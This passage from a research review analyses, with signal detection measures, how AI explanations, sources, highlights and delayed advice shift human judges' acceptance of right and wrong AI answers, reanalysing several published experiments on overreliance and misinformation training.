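Benk and Miller estimated the starting criterion at 1.16, a strong leaning towards saying that the theme was absent, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. They call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on which mistake is worse, missing a theme or reporting one that is absent.

They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people's knowledge of the task did not predict their criterion. That result shows only that experts and novices had similar criteria on average. Comparing their susceptibility would require testing whether recommendations shifted the two groups' criteria by different amounts.

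### Training that made people more suspicious

Research on misinformation shows why it can be misleading to measure only how well judges catch errors. Bad News and Go Viral! are online games that teach players the tricks behind fake news. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable or more manipulative after playing, and researchers took this as evidence that the games worked.

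Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five of these studies, using ratings of true headlines as well as fake ones. They measured discrimination by the AUC and response bias by an index that runs from −1 (calling everything true) to +1 (calling everything fake). These are some of their results:

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
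| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Comparison group for Go Viral!, 235 people | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The Bad News players in the table became more suspicious of all headlines but did not get significantly better at telling true from fake. The Go Viral! players did get better at this, but so did the comparison group, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the game.

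A change in criterion can alter the difference between the average ratings of true and fake headlines, so using that difference as the score doesn't solve the problem. If d′ stays at 1, moving c from −1 to 0 widens the gap between the true and false acceptance rates from 24 to 38 percentage points. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that added suspicion could look like a benefit with one set of headlines and like no effect with another, depending on how believable the headlines were at the start.

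One study of the game Bad News in India found a moderate gain in discrimination, but all participants saw the same set of headlines before playing and the same second set afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. The original gain may have occurred because the second set of headlines was easier.

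A larger analysis reached the opposite conclusion about such training. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News.

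The two sides may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a small-to-medium effect (0.30 standard deviations), but several of the earlier experiments they list found gains below 0.20. Small real gains are therefore plausible, but much of the apparent success in the early studies of Bad News came from a shift in criterion.

Training can improve discrimination in some tasks. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practiced on 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, a mix that could have taught them to call every image AI-generated. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion did not shift significantly (p = 0.23).

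### What to report

At a minimum, a paper should give the counts behind both acceptance rates for every format. Readers can then calculate any other score for themselves. Here is how two of the formats tested by Palod and colleagues would look, with 95% intervals that treat verdicts as independent:

| | Arguments for and against | Full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 96 (58% to 76%) | 75 of 100 (66% to 82%) |
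| Wrong answers accepted | 45 of 96 (37% to 57%) | 54 of 100 (44% to 63%) |
| d′ | 0.54 (0.18 to 0.90) | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) |
| c | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.39 (−0.57 to −0.21) |

Besides this table, readers need the number of judges and questions, the share of answers that were wrong, what judges knew about that share, and how long they took. If judges gave confidence ratings, the paper should also report the AUC.

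Researchers should also report how many verdicts were missing or "not sure", and how they counted them. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 786 people whether their teammates in a text chat were human or AI. About 16% of the answers were "not sure". The reported rates count these as not identifying the teammate as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.12 and a criterion c of 0.54. Leaving them out keeps d′ at 0.12 but lowers c to 0.37. People could hardly tell the difference under either counting rule, but the choice of rule changes the criterion considerably.

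### Weighing the two errors by their cost

A format's d′ can't show which mistakes an organization should prefer to make. Write p for the prevalence of wrong answers, L for the cost of accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and G for the cost of rejecting a right answer instead of accepting it. The average cost per answer is:

cost = p × false acceptance rate × L + (1 − p) × false rejection rate × G

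The best threshold also depends on these costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which in these terms becomes:

β = p ÷ (1 − p) × L ÷ G

The judge should accept an answer only if the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one. If the curves for right and wrong answers are equally wide, the matching criterion is c = ln(β) ÷ d′.

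Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and a false acceptance does 30 times as much harm as a false rejection, so β is 3.3. Judges with a d′ of 1 should then set c at 1.2, accepting only 24% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. Judges with a d′ of 2 should set c at 0.6, accepting 65% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Instructions and pay can move the criterion, so a format with high sensitivity and an unsuitable criterion may be easier to fix than one with low sensitivity.

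An experimenter who can't change the criterion can use the cost formula to compare formats as they are. With 10% wrong answers and the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report, the two-sided arguments would score better on this formula than the full reasoning trace only if a false acceptance were more than about nine times as bad as a false rejection. This assumes that the reported rates are accurate and would stay the same at that error rate.

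The formula can also show whether checking is worthwhile. With either of these formats, the judges' verdicts would be useful only if a false acceptance were roughly 5 to 13 times as harmful as a false rejection. Below that range, accepting every answer unread would do less harm than using the verdicts, and above it, rejecting every answer would.

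## Studies in which explanations made people accept wrong answers

Most studies measure overreliance on an AI by the false acceptance rate. Overreliance is easy to miss in an average over right and wrong answers. If the AI is better at a task than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their average score, even if nobody reads the explanation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the AI alone was more accurate than people assisted by it in earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions. In one of these studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time.

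### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants each classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants who had the AI's help all saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

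On average, the explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% of the time with highlights explaining the AI's answer. But when Bansal and colleagues analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately, they found that for beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

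On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right.

Each set of reviews contained only eight wrong AI answers, and the LSAT set contained seven. Every participant judged the same wrong answers, so both the general pattern and the exception could depend on a few particular mistakes.

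### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them hard to judge. Each worker saw 20 claims with one kind of help, and each group had 16 workers. ChatGPT's explanations gave a verdict and a short reason based on ten retrieved passages, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

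| Help | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was right | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. These averages alone would make explanations look like the better format.

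Each claim is either true or false, so the 35% means that people agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdict 65% of the time. People without any help gave the wrong verdict on 51% of these claims, so the explanations added 14 points. With such small groups, chance could explain that increase (p ≈ 0.10, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations). The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.03).

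The fourth row, in which people had both the explanation and the passages, is the comparison missing from the study by Irons and colleagues. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but they still sided with ChatGPT's wrong verdict 57% of the time.

Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim, instead of a one-sided explanation, made them much less likely to accept its mistakes, but also less accurate when the one-sided explanation would have been right. Sometimes the argument for the wrong side was convincing. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the wrong rank, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth.

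### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw an AI's answer to each question, which was right half the time, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources:

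| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 9 points and with wrong answers by 7, averaged over answers with and without sources. Sources without an explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. When answers had neither explanations nor sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

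People opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could. When they did, they agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people open sources more often. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources an AI provides.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those that came with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest drawing users' attention to contradictions. That is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for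 it, because the contradictions came from only three questions and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons.

### Highlighted reasoning

The highlights tested in *HoT*, which sped up checking, link facts in the AI's reasoning to the same facts in the question. The 63 participants were students who accepted or rejected ten answers each to math and reading problems, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw highlights on every answer and the other saw none:

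| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28% | 45% |

The 17-point rise in false acceptance is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but the 6-point rise in true acceptance could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4). Both p-values are rough because they are based on the assumptions that the groups were the same size and that the reported spreads are standard deviations between people.

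*HoT* argues that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, that holds if fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, for example, accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. But people would still accept 17 more of every 100 wrong answers with highlights than without, so highlights are a bad choice for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

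### How much was just a greater willingness to accept

The acceptance rates from these studies can show whether the explanations changed people's sensitivity (d′) or their criterion (c). "Accepting" here means giving the same answer as the AI, whether or not people saw it:

| Study | Change | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Explanation instead of no help | 0.25 to 0.74 | −0.15 to −0.76 |
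| Si and colleagues | Explanation added to passages | 0.91 to 0.95 | −0.35 to −0.65 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation added, with or without sources | −0.09 to −0.03 | −0.58 to −0.82 |
| *HoT* | Highlights added | 1.39 to 1.14 | −0.11 to −0.45 |

In every row, people became more inclined to accept answers. The one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested had the same effect. Sensitivity rose noticeably only in the first row, where the comparison was with no information, and that rise was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The drop in sensitivity with highlights could be due to chance.

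Stricter instructions or a different pay rule might therefore undo much of the harm, but none of these three studies tried that.

### Explanations that reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people overrely on AI when checking its output takes too much effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

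Five experiments with 731 people used mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. People's overall accuracy in those mazes also improved, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of the AI. The path made no difference in the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and the result for medium-sized mazes was inconclusive.

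In the second experiment, people read the same path in words ("left, up, right"). They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no path. Because the route was the same in both versions, this is good evidence that layout affects overreliance.

In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each judged only three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the fourth experiment, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

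The maze experiments show that explanations don't have to increase overreliance. But every wrong answer in these experiments came with a path that visibly broke the rules, whereas a language model can support a wrong answer with an argument in which nothing looks wrong.

### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to reduce overreliance by changing when people saw the AI's advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In two designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the other three, they saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

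These are people's choices of the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Advice delayed or on request | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Without any AI, people chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time, so bad advice made them do much worse in either case. Delaying the advice or showing it on request reduced overreliance by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy (57% compared with 56%). These figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with delayed or on-request advice, compared with 72% when they saw it immediately. Part of the drop in overreliance therefore came from people relying less on all advice, good or bad.

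Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so their result isn't specific evidence for making people decide first. Swaroop and colleagues' experiment on medicines for aliens is better evidence for that, because people who decided first agreed less with faulty advice, mainly under time pressure. Buçinca and colleagues also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so their study can't show whether the explanations caused any of the overreliance.

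### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argued in 2023 that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. The maze experiments support this, since a path that was easy to check reduced overreliance, while a description of the same path in words didn't. The benefit of sources in the study by Kim and colleagues is also consistent with their argument.

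The thesis is too strong, however, as a claim about average accuracy. It is more convincing as a claim about catching the AI's mistakes. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and some participants wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT. Trusting an AI that is usually right improves average accuracy without any checking.

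People who are able to check an answer can still miss its errors. The students in *HoT* could see the question and all the reasoning, but highlights made them accept more wrong answers. This may be because highlights make it easy to confirm that the AI copied a number correctly from the question, but don't show whether it used the number correctly. And most of the people who could open a source never did. An explanation probably has to make the error itself easy to see, and take so little effort to check that people actually check it.

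An experimenter could test this with text by showing two groups the same explanations and Wikipedia passages. One group would also see the relevant sentence beside each claim, while the other would have to find it in the passages. If the thesis is right, the first group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

### What this means for accept-or-reject judges

Only *HoT* and the studies by Palod and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues asked people to accept or reject the AI's answer. In the other studies in this section, people gave their own answer, and the researchers compared it with the AI's.

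With two possible answers, this makes little difference to the scoring, because anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must choose the right one. With more options, as in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, accuracy can be much lower than the rate at which people would reject a wrong answer. In the meal experiment, of the people who saw bad advice immediately, only 8% chose the right ingredient, but 36% chose something other than the AI's suggestion. An accept-or-reject experiment might have counted all 36% as correct rejections. Agreement with the AI is therefore the better figure to use from such studies.

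The maze experiments also required more effort than accepting or rejecting an answer, because people who noticed that the AI's path crossed a wall still had to find the right exit. Someone who only had to judge the answer could reject it as soon as they saw the crossing, so the highlighted path might help them even more.

Not all of these studies used weak judges. Bansal and colleagues' participants could classify 82% of the beer reviews correctly without help. The participants in the studies by Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues were closer to weak judges, because the researchers had chosen claims and questions that most people find hard.

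Making people decide first is also harder to apply to weak judges. Someone who can't solve a physics problem has no answer to give before seeing the AI's. They could first judge the AI's answer without its explanation, but they might then stick to a verdict that was little more than a guess. Delaying the explanation or showing it only on request doesn't require a first verdict, so an experimenter could test either method with any judge.
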